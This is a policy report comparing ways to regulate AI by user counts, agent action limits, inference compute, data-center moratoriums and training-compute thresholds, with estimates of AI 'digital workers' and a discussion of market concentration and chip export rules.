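California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to generative AI systems with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users. It mainly requires their makers to help people identify AI-generated images, video and audio, while in another country a million users can lead to a full safety assessment.

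### Limiting what agents do alone

Regulators could also consider how much an AI system does without human involvement. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes limiting how many actions an AI agent can take in a row before a human has to step in. An agent is a system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, in addition to answering questions.

Like Ansari, he thinks training compute does not reflect abilities that come from reasoning at run time, but he also sees problems with measuring inference compute. An agent can store the result of a long calculation and reuse it later with almost no further computation, so it is hard to know where one run ends and another begins.

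Under the simplest version of Osogami's rule, a regulator would allow sequences of 100 actions once there was enough evidence that all sequences of 99 carried very low risk. Developers would submit a list of the actions their agent could take, a proposed limit and evidence from shorter sequences. The count might include only actions that affect the outside world. When several agents work together, the regulator would count their actions jointly, but he has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

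His limit is meant to prevent human extinction and is less useful against reliance on AI. Suppose a benefits agency's AI takes 12 actions to decide each claim and decides 2 million claims a year. It stays well below a limit of 100 actions, even though no official has read any of the claims. A regulator who wanted to preserve human involvement would also have to count the decisions that no person had reviewed.

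### Late and disputed counts

A developer can estimate training compute before it has any customers, but it can count users only once people are using the product. ChatGPT's search feature had 11.2 million monthly EU users in a count from October 2024 and 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. The average over the next six months was 120.4 million, far above the threshold. The extra duties begin in January 2027, 15 months after that period ended.

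Part of the delay came from deciding how to classify ChatGPT. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing its status in April 2026. Enforcement can take even longer. According to PPC Land, the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu about two years after designating it.

A lower threshold or an assessment before launch, as in China, would shorten the delay. The delay matters less for harms that build up gradually than for a model that could help somebody make a weapon. But people may already depend on a service by the time the rules apply to it, which would make it harder for a regulator to demand large changes.

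Companies can also dispute the numbers. Stripchat, an adult website, reported about 31 million monthly EU users, while the Commission relied on a figure of about 62 million. They disagreed over how to exclude people who looked at one page and left. Stripchat later revised its figure to 37 million. The EU's General Court upheld the designation even though neither the DSA nor the Commission requires a particular counting method, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). An error that halved the user count would have left ChatGPT well above the threshold but put Roblox below it. Roblox, a gaming platform, was designated on the same day as ChatGPT with 46.6 million users.

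### What a user count leaves out

A user count gives every user the same weight. Thirty million people who ask a chatbot for recipes count for far more than 40 judges who use one to help set bail, although a bad answer to a judge could put somebody in jail. The AI Act covers uses such as hiring, lending and criminal justice in separate rules for high-risk systems, which lawmakers have postponed. Those rules can apply to the judges' program however few people use it, so a user count makes more sense as an addition to rules on particular uses than as a substitute for them.

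A threshold applied to each model separately also misses effects that no single model causes. Suppose ten assistants have 8 million users each, with no overlap, and have all picked up the same political slant from similar training data. If the threshold is 10 million users, none of them reaches it, although 80 million people are getting slanted answers. Job losses are even harder to trace to one model. An employer may use several and switch between them, and would probably have cut the same jobs if any one of them had not existed.

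Lowering the threshold would cover the ten assistants but would not make any one developer responsible for their combined effect. The monthly reports that Röttger and colleagues propose might be more useful. Many of the reporting companies would offer models below the higher threshold, so the regulator could see how use was growing across the market and how much of it went to a few models.

### Whether the duties fit

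If the Commission designated Model B under the AI Act because of its reach, the developer would take on duties that lawmakers wrote largely for frontier models. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties, and the chairs who led its drafting say they apply to the most advanced models on the market.

According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers who follow the final Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. The list omits labor displacement, dependence on AI and errors that many institutions share. Harmful manipulation is the closest of the four to the biases in the reach study, but it may not cover unintended bias.

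Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives harm to democratic processes as an example. Political bias could therefore come under the Code, but that would depend largely on whether the developer identified it as a systemic risk, and a company has little reason to look hard for a problem that might force it to change a popular product.

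Röttger and colleagues were fairly optimistic about the third draft of the Code. They found that it put little emphasis on reach, but that most of its obligations were general enough to cover risks from reach. For example, a developer could report tests for bias alongside tests for dangerous capabilities. Other obligations would do little for Model B's users, since protecting the model's parameters from theft would not make its medical answers more accurate. The safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also applies to models, not AI systems, whereas advertising and default settings are usually features of the service built around a model.

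The DSA's duties are better suited to epistemic erosion. OpenAI has to assess risks to elections and to users' well-being. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that the law names media pluralism, so OpenAI should also examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects how many readers publishers get. But the risks in the Commission's announcement do not include job losses, or what would happen to firms and public offices if OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT.

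Röttger and colleagues warn that adding reach to the AI Act's test could burden more companies and draw attention away from frontier capabilities. The regulator would need staff who can evaluate political and cultural bias as well as staff who can test for cyberattacks, and some governments would regard the work on bias as political. The researchers leave policymakers to decide whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

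## The view that limiting inference compute limits the AI workforce

AI needs chips and electricity for every task, so a government that limited either would also limit how much work AI could do in a day, even if the models kept improving. This limit would apply regardless of the number of users, which is a poor guide to job losses because an employer with one account could use AI to do the work of a thousand clerks.

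### Counting digital workers

A digital worker is the amount of AI output equivalent to one full-time human, counted only on tasks that AI can do. The number of digital workers depends on two quantities:

digital workers = tokens available per day ÷ tokens needed for one human workday

Suppose a company can generate 1 billion tokens a day, and one bookkeeper's daily work takes 1 million. The company then has 1,000 digital bookkeepers. A law that halved its supply of tokens would leave it with 500.

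In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, used this method to estimate how many digital workers OpenAI could run. Epoch was studying economic growth and did not propose a cap, but it started from a fact that also explains why a cap might appeal to people. Companies can double their stock of AI chips in a year, which is much faster than the human population can grow.

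Epoch first estimated the supply of tokens. Working from press reports, it put OpenAI's total computing power at the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 AI chips and estimated that 44% of this, or roughly 480,000 chips, went to inference. Chips rarely run near their top speed, so Epoch assumed that these ran at between 5% and 30% of it, which still allowed about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. OpenAI's inference chips could therefore do about as much computation in a day as a model's entire training must use to reach the EU threshold.

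GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, probably used between 100 billion and 600 billion FLOP per token. Dividing 10²⁵ FLOP a day by those figures gives 17 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch also estimated the supply from usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, or 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens per message. API use would add perhaps a quarter as many, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Epoch combined the two methods and settled on a median of 19 trillion.

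It is harder to work out how many tokens equal a day of human work. Epoch first used the speed of thought, which it put at 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens:

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million digital workers

This assumes that GPT-5 gets as much done with one token as a person does with one token's worth of thinking. Epoch's other method avoids that assumption by using METR's tests on software tasks. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day would take between 800,000 and 8 million:

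19 trillion ÷ 8 million ≈ 2.4 million digital workers

19 trillion ÷ 800,000 ≈ 24 million digital workers

Epoch combined the two methods because the right conversion rate between tokens and human work depends on the task. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than one would estimate from a person's thinking time. The combined estimate had a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

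The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom. A legislator who wanted to hold OpenAI to 5 million digital workers could not tell from this estimate whether the company was far over the limit or far under it. Some researchers instead divide a company's computing power by that of a human brain, often put at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which gives OpenAI only about 100,000 workers. That is about 70 times smaller than 7 million (Epoch gives the gap as 500 times, which does not fit its own figures).

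All these numbers describe OpenAI in autumn 2025. They would change with its chips, its models and the number of tokens those models use per task.

### What seven million digital workers could do

Epoch warns against reading its estimate as 7 million lost jobs. Most jobs include some tasks that AI could not do with any amount of inference, and the formula does not account for them. The estimate also measures capacity regardless of how people use it, and a large share of ChatGPT's messages are questions about recipes or homework that no one would have been paid to answer.

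Seven million digital workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but the world's working population is hundreds of times larger than that. Their effect would depend on where they worked. Epoch notes that the leading AI companies together employ around 10,000 people, so even a small share of the digital workers, if they could do AI research, would outnumber the people now doing it.

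In the formula, compute determines how much work AI can do, and capability determines which kinds. A cap would make employers compete for a limited supply of tokens, which they would use where they saved the most money, but it would not prevent AI from learning to do payroll. On Epoch's figures, an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 if a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 does. Even at the narrowest gap, $50 against $10, token prices would have to rise fivefold for GPT-5 to cost as much as the engineer. A later section considers how a cap or a token tax would affect prices.

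A second analysis by Epoch AI considers a far larger AI workforce. For this analysis, GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, sorted the tasks in a US government database of occupations and classified about 34% of them as tasks people could do remotely. Only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks in the remote group, so automating remote work would change many more jobs than it eliminated.

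The author then asked what would happen to US output if AI multiplied the amount of remote labor by 100 to 1,000. The answer depends mostly on whether remote work can replace in-person work. If it mostly cannot, output about doubles. If it easily can, output grows more than tenfold, which the author thinks is more likely.

The arithmetic of the pessimistic case is simple. With R for remote labor and N for in-person labor, both starting at 1, it is roughly:

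output = 1 ÷ (0.34/R + 0.66/N)

Suppose R rises to 100, and half of the remote workers who lose their jobs move to in-person work, which raises N to about 1.26. Output then rises to 1.9. Raising R further to 1,000 adds almost nothing, because there are now too few people to do the in-person work, such as pouring concrete.

Epoch estimates that an increase of this size would take tens of billions of digital workers, more than a thousand times its median estimate for OpenAI. A fairly loose cap could therefore prevent the most extreme scenario, along with the growth it would bring. A cap would have to be much tighter to protect people whose tasks AI can already do.

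### More inference per task, fewer copies

The number of tokens needed for a day's work, the other half of the formula, is also changing as developers let models reason for longer. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains how this affects the number of copies a company can run.

When a developer finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run copies of it. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has estimated that this would allow millions of copies. But if the new model owes its ability to using 100 times as much inference on each task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed. Ord notes that the amount of human-equivalent work per day falls by a factor of 100 either way. Epoch's median implies about 2.7 million tokens per workday, so if a day's work took 270 million instead, OpenAI's 7 million digital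 workers would fall to 70,000.

Ord concludes that the first AI systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do. Policymakers could then see such systems demonstrated, and researchers could study their safety, before employers had much reason to buy them. A cap on inference compute would be very effective in that period, since each digital worker would need so much of it, but it would be less necessary because the high cost would already discourage employers from replacing people.

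That protection may be temporary. Ord describes a way for developers to turn slow reasoning into fast answers. They have a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers without it, and repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. It started from nothing, and after 40 days its final version could play at a professional level without searching through future moves. Ord is unsure whether the method would work as well for language models. If it did, a company could run many more digital workers on the same chips.

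More efficient models would weaken a fixed cap in the same way. Ansari reports that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by about a factor of three each year, and that the cost of inference is falling even faster. If the compute needed per task fell by a factor of three a year, a cap that allowed 7 million digital workers would allow 21 million after one year and 63 million after two. Legislators would have to keep tightening the cap to hold the workforce steady. Capping tokens instead of FLOP would solve part of this problem, since using less compute per token would no longer loosen the limit, but companies would then try to get more work out of each token.

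### Metering and rationing

The companies that run models already count tokens, because they bill for them. Ansari uses documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business to rate twenty mechanisms for governing inference on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Counting the tokens in each request and separately counting the tokens a model spends on reasoning both get the highest rating.

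Ansari gives the same rating to two ways of enforcing a limit, licensing and rate limits. Under licensing, a provider gives access only to approved customers. A rate limit caps how much each customer can use in a given time. Anthropic, for instance, allowed first-tier customers 50 requests a minute and fourth-tier customers 4,000. A regulator could order providers to lower such limits without imposing any controls on chips. By contrast, Ansari rates monitoring the power used by each request as speculative. Data centers have electricity meters, but none of the four companies reports energy use per request.

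A "currently deployable" rating means only that at least one major provider uses the underlying technology commercially, not that a regulator could trust the results. The ratings are largely one person's judgment, though a second rater who checked seven of the twenty agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. Ansari finds that most of the mechanisms rely on an honest provider. He considers none of them adequate against a government that runs the models itself and wants to evade the rules, and he thinks only three, including rate limits, would help at all.

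A cap on the AI workforce would also have to limit total use. Today's rate limits apply to each customer separately, so total use still grows as customers join. A national cap would need a running total across all providers and a rule for what happens if that total reaches the limit before the year ends. The total would miss companies that run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own hardware. It would also depend on AI companies to meter their own staff's use, and Epoch worries most about digital workers doing AI research inside those companies.

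A government might prefer to ration compute by sector, a form of what Sastry and colleagues call allocation. It could let hospitals and laboratories use as much as they wanted and give call centers a fixed amount.

Providers would then need to know what their customers were doing. Ansari thinks they can already identify an account and trace its requests, but they could know that a customer is a bank without knowing whether it is using AI to detect fraud or replace tellers. He says it might help to log which parts of a model each request activates, so that providers could distinguish coding, for example, from looking up facts. He thinks they could offer this within two or three years. But programmers work in every sector, so a regulator could not use a log of coding requests to ration a particular industry's compute.

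### Limiting data centers

A government could avoid most of this detail by limiting buildings, chips or electricity. An H100, with its share of servers and cooling, draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts. A 20-megawatt data center could therefore run about 14,000 of them, enough for some 200,000 digital workers at Epoch's median. The calculation gets less reliable over time because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity.

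Inference is also easier to spread out than training. A large training run benefits from having all its chips in one place, whereas a company can answer users' requests from many smaller sites. Ord expects this to make it harder for governments to oversee AI by watching the largest data centers. If a limit applied only to sites above 20 megawatts, a company could build five separate 19-megawatt sites and serve the same customers. A limit on each company's total, or the country's, would prevent this, but officials would have to find and inspect the small sites too.

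### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to stop the construction of AI data centers, partly to protect jobs. Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March. The bill begins with warnings from technology executives and others, many of them about work. They include Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and a report that Amazon plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. In their summary, as quoted in TechRadar's *Congress is way behind where it should be*, the sponsors promise to stop a race between countries to "eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs".

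Under the bill, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data center. The definition covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or the dense power supply that AI hardware needs. A company could not avoid the ban just by building smaller sites, though it might argue that none of them operated "at scale".

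The ban would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release and include policies to prevent job displacement and share the industry's wealth with the public. They would have to keep new data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills or receiving subsidies, and let local communities reject the centers. Congress would also have to end the ban expressly.

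This makes the bill more a way to put pressure on companies than a cap on AI labor. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez argued that a pause would give lawmakers time to understand the risks and protect working families, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Companies that want to build data centers would have a reason to accept job protections in return for an end to the pause. But the bill doesn't specify those protections, and Congress might find "policies in place to prevent job displacement" much harder to write than a rule on electricity bills.

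The moratorium would be a fairly loose limit on the number of digital workers. Companies could keep running every data center they already had, and could move chips from training to inference. If OpenAI had done that with all 1.1 million H100-equivalents in Epoch's estimate, it would have had about 16 million digital workers instead of 7 million. More efficient models would increase that number. The ban on upgrades might stop companies from replacing old chips with faster ones, but the bill does not define an upgrade.

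The bill would also require the Energy Department to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center, covering water, energy, noise, wages and the number of people employed there. The reports would not have to cover chips, tokens or jobs lost elsewhere, so legislators could not use them to tell whether the moratorium was limiting AI labor.

Companies might respond by building data centers abroad. To discourage this, the bill would ban exports of chips and computers for AI use to countries without comparable laws. American employers could still buy AI services from foreign data centers that were already running.

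The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Los Angeles Times that a moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs. Democratic Senator John Fetterman objected that a pause would help China take the lead in AI. The newspaper reported in March that most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea and that the bill was unlikely to advance. A House version followed in June. In July, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that the House energy committee was about to vote on data center legislation and was not considering a moratorium. Both versions were still in committee at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

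The November elections somewhat improved the moratorium's chances of passing. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 17 November, a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for the moratorium to pass. But the sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress begins on 3 January, and President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centers, could veto it.

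Jobs were also less prominent in the campaign by then. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, hosted the November event, and Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) attributes the backlash against data centers to their effects on energy costs and the environment. Other Democrats are pursuing narrower bills. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio told a conference in December that people in his district worry about losing work to AI, but Saxena's *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (2026) describes his planned package as dealing with electricity rates, water, land and secrecy agreements.

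## The view that compute rules concentrate AI and add to the problem

A ban on new data centers would leave the existing ones with their current owners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and under a ban no rival could build a new American site to compete with it. Critics similarly object that compute rules in general would leave fewer companies owning AI and fewer models in use, which would worsen monoculture and give ordinary people less influence.

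Supporters of compute governance concede part of this argument. Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could use such rules to "prop up the powerful". In 2024, they thought control over computation was still fairly widely distributed outside the chip supply chain. A central authority over computing power would change that, and companies might try to use it for their own ends.

### Compliance costs and licenses

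Testing a model, writing a safety framework and hiring lawyers costs a developer roughly the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If these requirements cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 10%.

But a company has to spend a lot on training before a threshold law applies to it at all. If an H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run at the EU threshold costs about $14 million:

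10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 7 million chip-hours

A run at the California and New York threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP costs ten times as much, about $140 million. The $5 million compliance bill would equal 36% of the cost of the smaller run but less than 4% of the larger one. The real shares would be lower, because developers also pay for staff, data and failed experiments. Still, the critics have a better case against the EU's threshold than against the American ones. Their case gets stronger as chips improve and 10²⁵ FLOP becomes cheaper, because a threshold that affects few companies today could eventually cover much of the industry. Sastry and colleagues raise a similar concern about identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power.

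Licenses could protect established companies more directly. The EU, California and New York laws do not require developers to get permission before training a model, but some proposals would require approval before release. If approval took nine months, an established company could keep selling last year's model while it waited, but a startup with nothing to sell would have to pay its staff with investors' money.

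Established companies can also influence what the license requires. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, warn about strategic lobbying and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. They note that OpenAI had called for more regulation. A company may ask for rules because it thinks its product is dangerous, so this isn't evidence of capture. Vipra and Korinek themselves suggest regulating the most advanced developers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for price, quality and equal access.

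Some technical controls would also create new centers of power. Requiring several parties to agree to unlock a risky training run would stop one reckless company from acting alone, but Sastry and colleagues point out that it would also let each party block the others' research.

### Security and open models

Rules that require developers to protect a model's parameters from theft are hard to reconcile with open-weight models. A developer that wanted to publish a model covered by such a rule might have to persuade the regulator that the model needed no protection. It might instead train a smaller model or keep the large one private. Customers would then have to use a private model through the developer or one of its cloud partners, whereas dozens of companies could have hosted an open version.

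Vipra and Korinek think open models ease the concern about concentration but bring greater risks of accidents and abuse. A government may reasonably restrict open models to reduce those risks, even if this increases concentration, especially if a model could help someone build a weapon. Restrictions make less sense for an ordinary model that people use to summarize documents, and a threshold based on training compute can't always distinguish the two.

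### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government came close to allocating AI chips worldwide in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was meant to keep advanced AI away from China and other adversaries while letting the rest of the world buy American chips under certain conditions. According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, it was also designed to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries.

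The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy AI chips without restriction, and China, Russia and other adversaries remained largely cut off. About 120 countries fell in between, according to Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs*. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out how much computing power buyers in this middle group could get, measured in advanced AI chip equivalents.

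| Buyer in a middle-group country | Limit |
|---|---|
| Anyone placing a small order | About 1,700 chips, with no license and no effect on the country's cap |
| All companies without verified status | 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if the government signed an agreement with the US |
| A verified company based outside the close allies | 320,000 chips over two years |
| A verified company based in the US or a close ally | 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in any one country |

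An American cloud company with the equivalent of 4 million chips could have placed 280,000 of them in Malaysia. A verified Malaysian company could have bought 320,000, so the limits did not obviously favor the American one. But the American company would have needed only one approval for the whole world, and its allowance would have grown with its fleet. With 8 million chips, it could have placed 560,000 in Malaysia, while the Malaysian company's limit stayed the same. Malaysian companies that failed to get verified status would have had to share the country's limit of 50,000 chips.

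Large American cloud companies would therefore probably have gained market share in these countries, although Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that they had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The paper infers that one purpose of the rule was to make other countries depend on American AI infrastructure, which would make concentration one of the rule's aims.

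Oracle, an American cloud provider, and Nvidia, which would have sold fewer chips, objected to the rule. They warned that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese alternatives, and seven Republican senators made the same argument. If they were right, the rule would have given American companies a larger share of a smaller market and left the world with a greater number of independent suppliers.

The rule also discouraged open models less than critics might expect. It restricted transfers of the parameters of advanced closed models and set security standards for storing them, but it did not restrict the publication of open models' parameters. A developer could have avoided the transfer restrictions by releasing its model openly.

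None of this took effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The announcement, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), objected to the burden on companies and the insult of giving dozens of countries "second-tier status", but did not mention concentration.

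### The rule that replaced it

Officials took another 18 months to rescind the rule formally. In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a replacement that would have required foreign buyers of 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300 chips to also invest in American AI infrastructure. That could have doubled their costs, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, and only very rich buyers could have afforded it. The department withdrew the draft in March.

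The final replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. It mainly aims to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries, but it also favors American buyers. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States. For exempt shipments, the supplier only has to send the government monthly reports, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An exporter therefore needs a license to send chips to a Malaysian data-center company, but could send the same chips to Microsoft in Malaysia without one.

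Chip designers face a similar test. Factories need a license to transfer certain advanced chips unless the government has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers based in Israel and some other countries cannot qualify as authorized. Those the government has not already approved face immediate disruption, which could leave customers with fewer kinds of chips to choose from.

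The critics' claim about approved buyers is therefore more than hypothetical. But the government adopted these controls for national security, and they restrict hardware whether the buyer wants it for training or inference. They provide little evidence about the effects of a transparency law with a training threshold.

### Concentration before the rules

Vipra and Korinek described a highly concentrated market in September 2023, before any government had adopted a training threshold. OpenAI was clearly in the lead, and its few serious competitors had ties to large technology companies. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $100 million or more, while answering one more question cost very little. A $100 million training bill comes to $100 per customer for a company with a million customers, but only $1 for a company with 100 million. A new company therefore has to find a lot of customers quickly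 or charge more than its competitors.

Developers can adapt one model to many industries, which gives large companies a further advantage. Large companies also had better access to data, chips and experienced researchers. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tended toward natural monopoly, meaning that one company could supply it more cheaply than several. They expected much stronger competition among less advanced models, where a new developer needs less money.

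Part of that argument is out of date, because serving customers is no longer a minor expense. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Spreading training costs over more customers is somewhat less of an advantage when each customer is expensive to serve. But a newcomer also has to find enough chips to serve its customers, which is difficult when larger companies have already reserved much of the supply.

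Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause. An increase of that size would add about $4 million to the $14 million training run in the earlier example, nearly as much as the assumed annual cost of compliance. Competitors' demand for chips could therefore cost a small developer about as much as complying with a fairly expensive law.

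### Who uses the world's AI compute

Epoch's September 2026 estimates cover five large developers and include the chips they use for research, training and inference. The figures are for December 2025 and are given in H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
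| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. In May, Epoch had estimated that the world's working AI chips were equivalent to 12 million to 16 million H100s, depending on how long companies take to install new ones. The five developers would therefore have used between 38% and 51% of the total. Epoch concluded that they probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models and other uses such as recommending videos and choosing advertisements.

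Ownership of AI chips is distributed differently from their use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing power, but their AI laboratories use only part of it. Use is the better measure of who controls the most capable models, while ownership matters more for who could cut off the supply of computing power.

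The leading developers' share of the world's computing power is growing. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled. Epoch illustrates that if two companies together started with 20% of the total and those growth rates continued, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. This projection extrapolates from a short period, and it may fail because chip production cannot keep up. Epoch attributes the growth to revenue, funding and demand, and does not include regulation among the causes. Anthropic's annualized revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

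### A separate Chinese line

Export controls may have made AI less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that controls give the targeted countries more reason to develop their own chips. Chinese developers that cannot count on buying Nvidia chips also have a reason to make models that need less computing power or run on Chinese hardware. Epoch notes that demand for open-weight models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, may be surging and that these models are not far behind the leading ones in quality.

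China would probably have had AI companies without the controls, given its large market and its government's ambitions, and the controls may have held some of them back by leaving them short of chips. RAND (2026) tracked visits to American and Chinese chatbot sites in 135 countries from April 2024 to May 2025, which includes the launch of DeepSeek's R1 model, and examined prices, languages and government diplomacy as reasons for adoption. Data on visits can show whether people are using a wider range of models, but not how many of those models would exist without the controls.

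### Separating regulation from cost

If training thresholds discourage developers, the effect should be visible in how much compute they use to train models. Rising costs alone would make models gradually rarer as training compute increases, with no sudden change at 10²⁵ FLOP. If many developers stopped just short of that number, the EU's rules would be the likely reason. The critics would be right about concentration if small companies avoided crossing the threshold while large ones crossed it anyway. Figures on what companies of different sizes spend on compliance would help explain any such difference.

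For chip controls, the November 2026 rule offers a better test because it treats American and local companies differently in only some countries. Researchers could compare ownership of new data-center capacity in the five countries with ownership in similar countries where no license is needed. American companies' share should rise faster in the five countries after November if the rule concentrates ownership, and at about the same rate in both groups if cost is the main cause.

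The comparison would be imperfect because the government chose those five countries for their risk of smuggling, and Chinese customers may have been unusually important there. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Researchers would also need better records from the other countries, with similar figures that include some from before the rule took effect.

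## The view that compute rules should stay narrow and other institutions should act

The main defenders of training thresholds admit that thresholds miss job losses and most other structural harms. They want thresholds for a different purpose and expect other rules to deal with how people use AI, so they don't see this as a flaw. Some researchers go further and think the ordinary tools of government can handle most of AI's effects. Others, including the heads of some AI companies, want to slow the most advanced training to give society time to prepare.

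### A first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, suggest that regulators start with the risk they want to reduce, then ask which models could pose it, what measurable feature those models share, at what level of that feature the risk begins, and what developers above that level should have to do. These questions lead fairly naturally to training compute when the risk is large-scale harm from very capable models. But a regulator worried about unfair hiring would get stuck looking for a shared feature, since an employer can reject people unfairly with almost any model.

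They compare thresholds to the first stage of an environmental investigation. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and investigates more thoroughly only if it does. Similarly, a developer that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the government and test its model, and the test results should mostly determine which safeguards it needs.

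Heim and Koessler don't want compute to decide much more than that, because it is a crude guide to risk. Training compute correlates with how few errors a model makes in prediction, which correlates with what the model can do, which correlates with how dangerous it is. Suppose each of these three correlations is 0.8 and nothing else connects the four quantities. The correlation between compute and danger is then:

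0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Job losses involve at least one more step, from what a model can do to how many employers use it. If that step also had a correlation of 0.8, the overall correlation would fall to 0.41. The 0.8 is made up, but every imperfect step weakens the connection between training compute and job losses.

Compute is still useful for finding models that might have abilities nobody expected. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely add or subtract, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Tests are hard to write for abilities no one has thought of, so it makes sense to examine the largest models closely. But even for dangerous capabilities, a compute threshold can miss some models. The same article describes MegaSyn, a specialized drug-discovery tool that found tens of thousands of highly toxic candidate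 molecules in under six hours once researchers told it to look for them.

Lowering the threshold would be a poor way to cover structural risks. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would have covered more than 200 models by the article's count, but the regulator still would not have known which ones people relied on.

Heim and Koessler conclude that most AI rules should not depend on training compute. They would address bias in hiring, education and public services mainly through rules on those uses. They see a loose connection between training compute and how much people rely on a model, since people tend to use more capable models more widely and for more important work. But more capable models may make fewer mistakes, and they say there is too little data to tell which effect is larger. They suggest supplementing a compute threshold with the number of users if regulators want to be sure of covering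 the most popular models.

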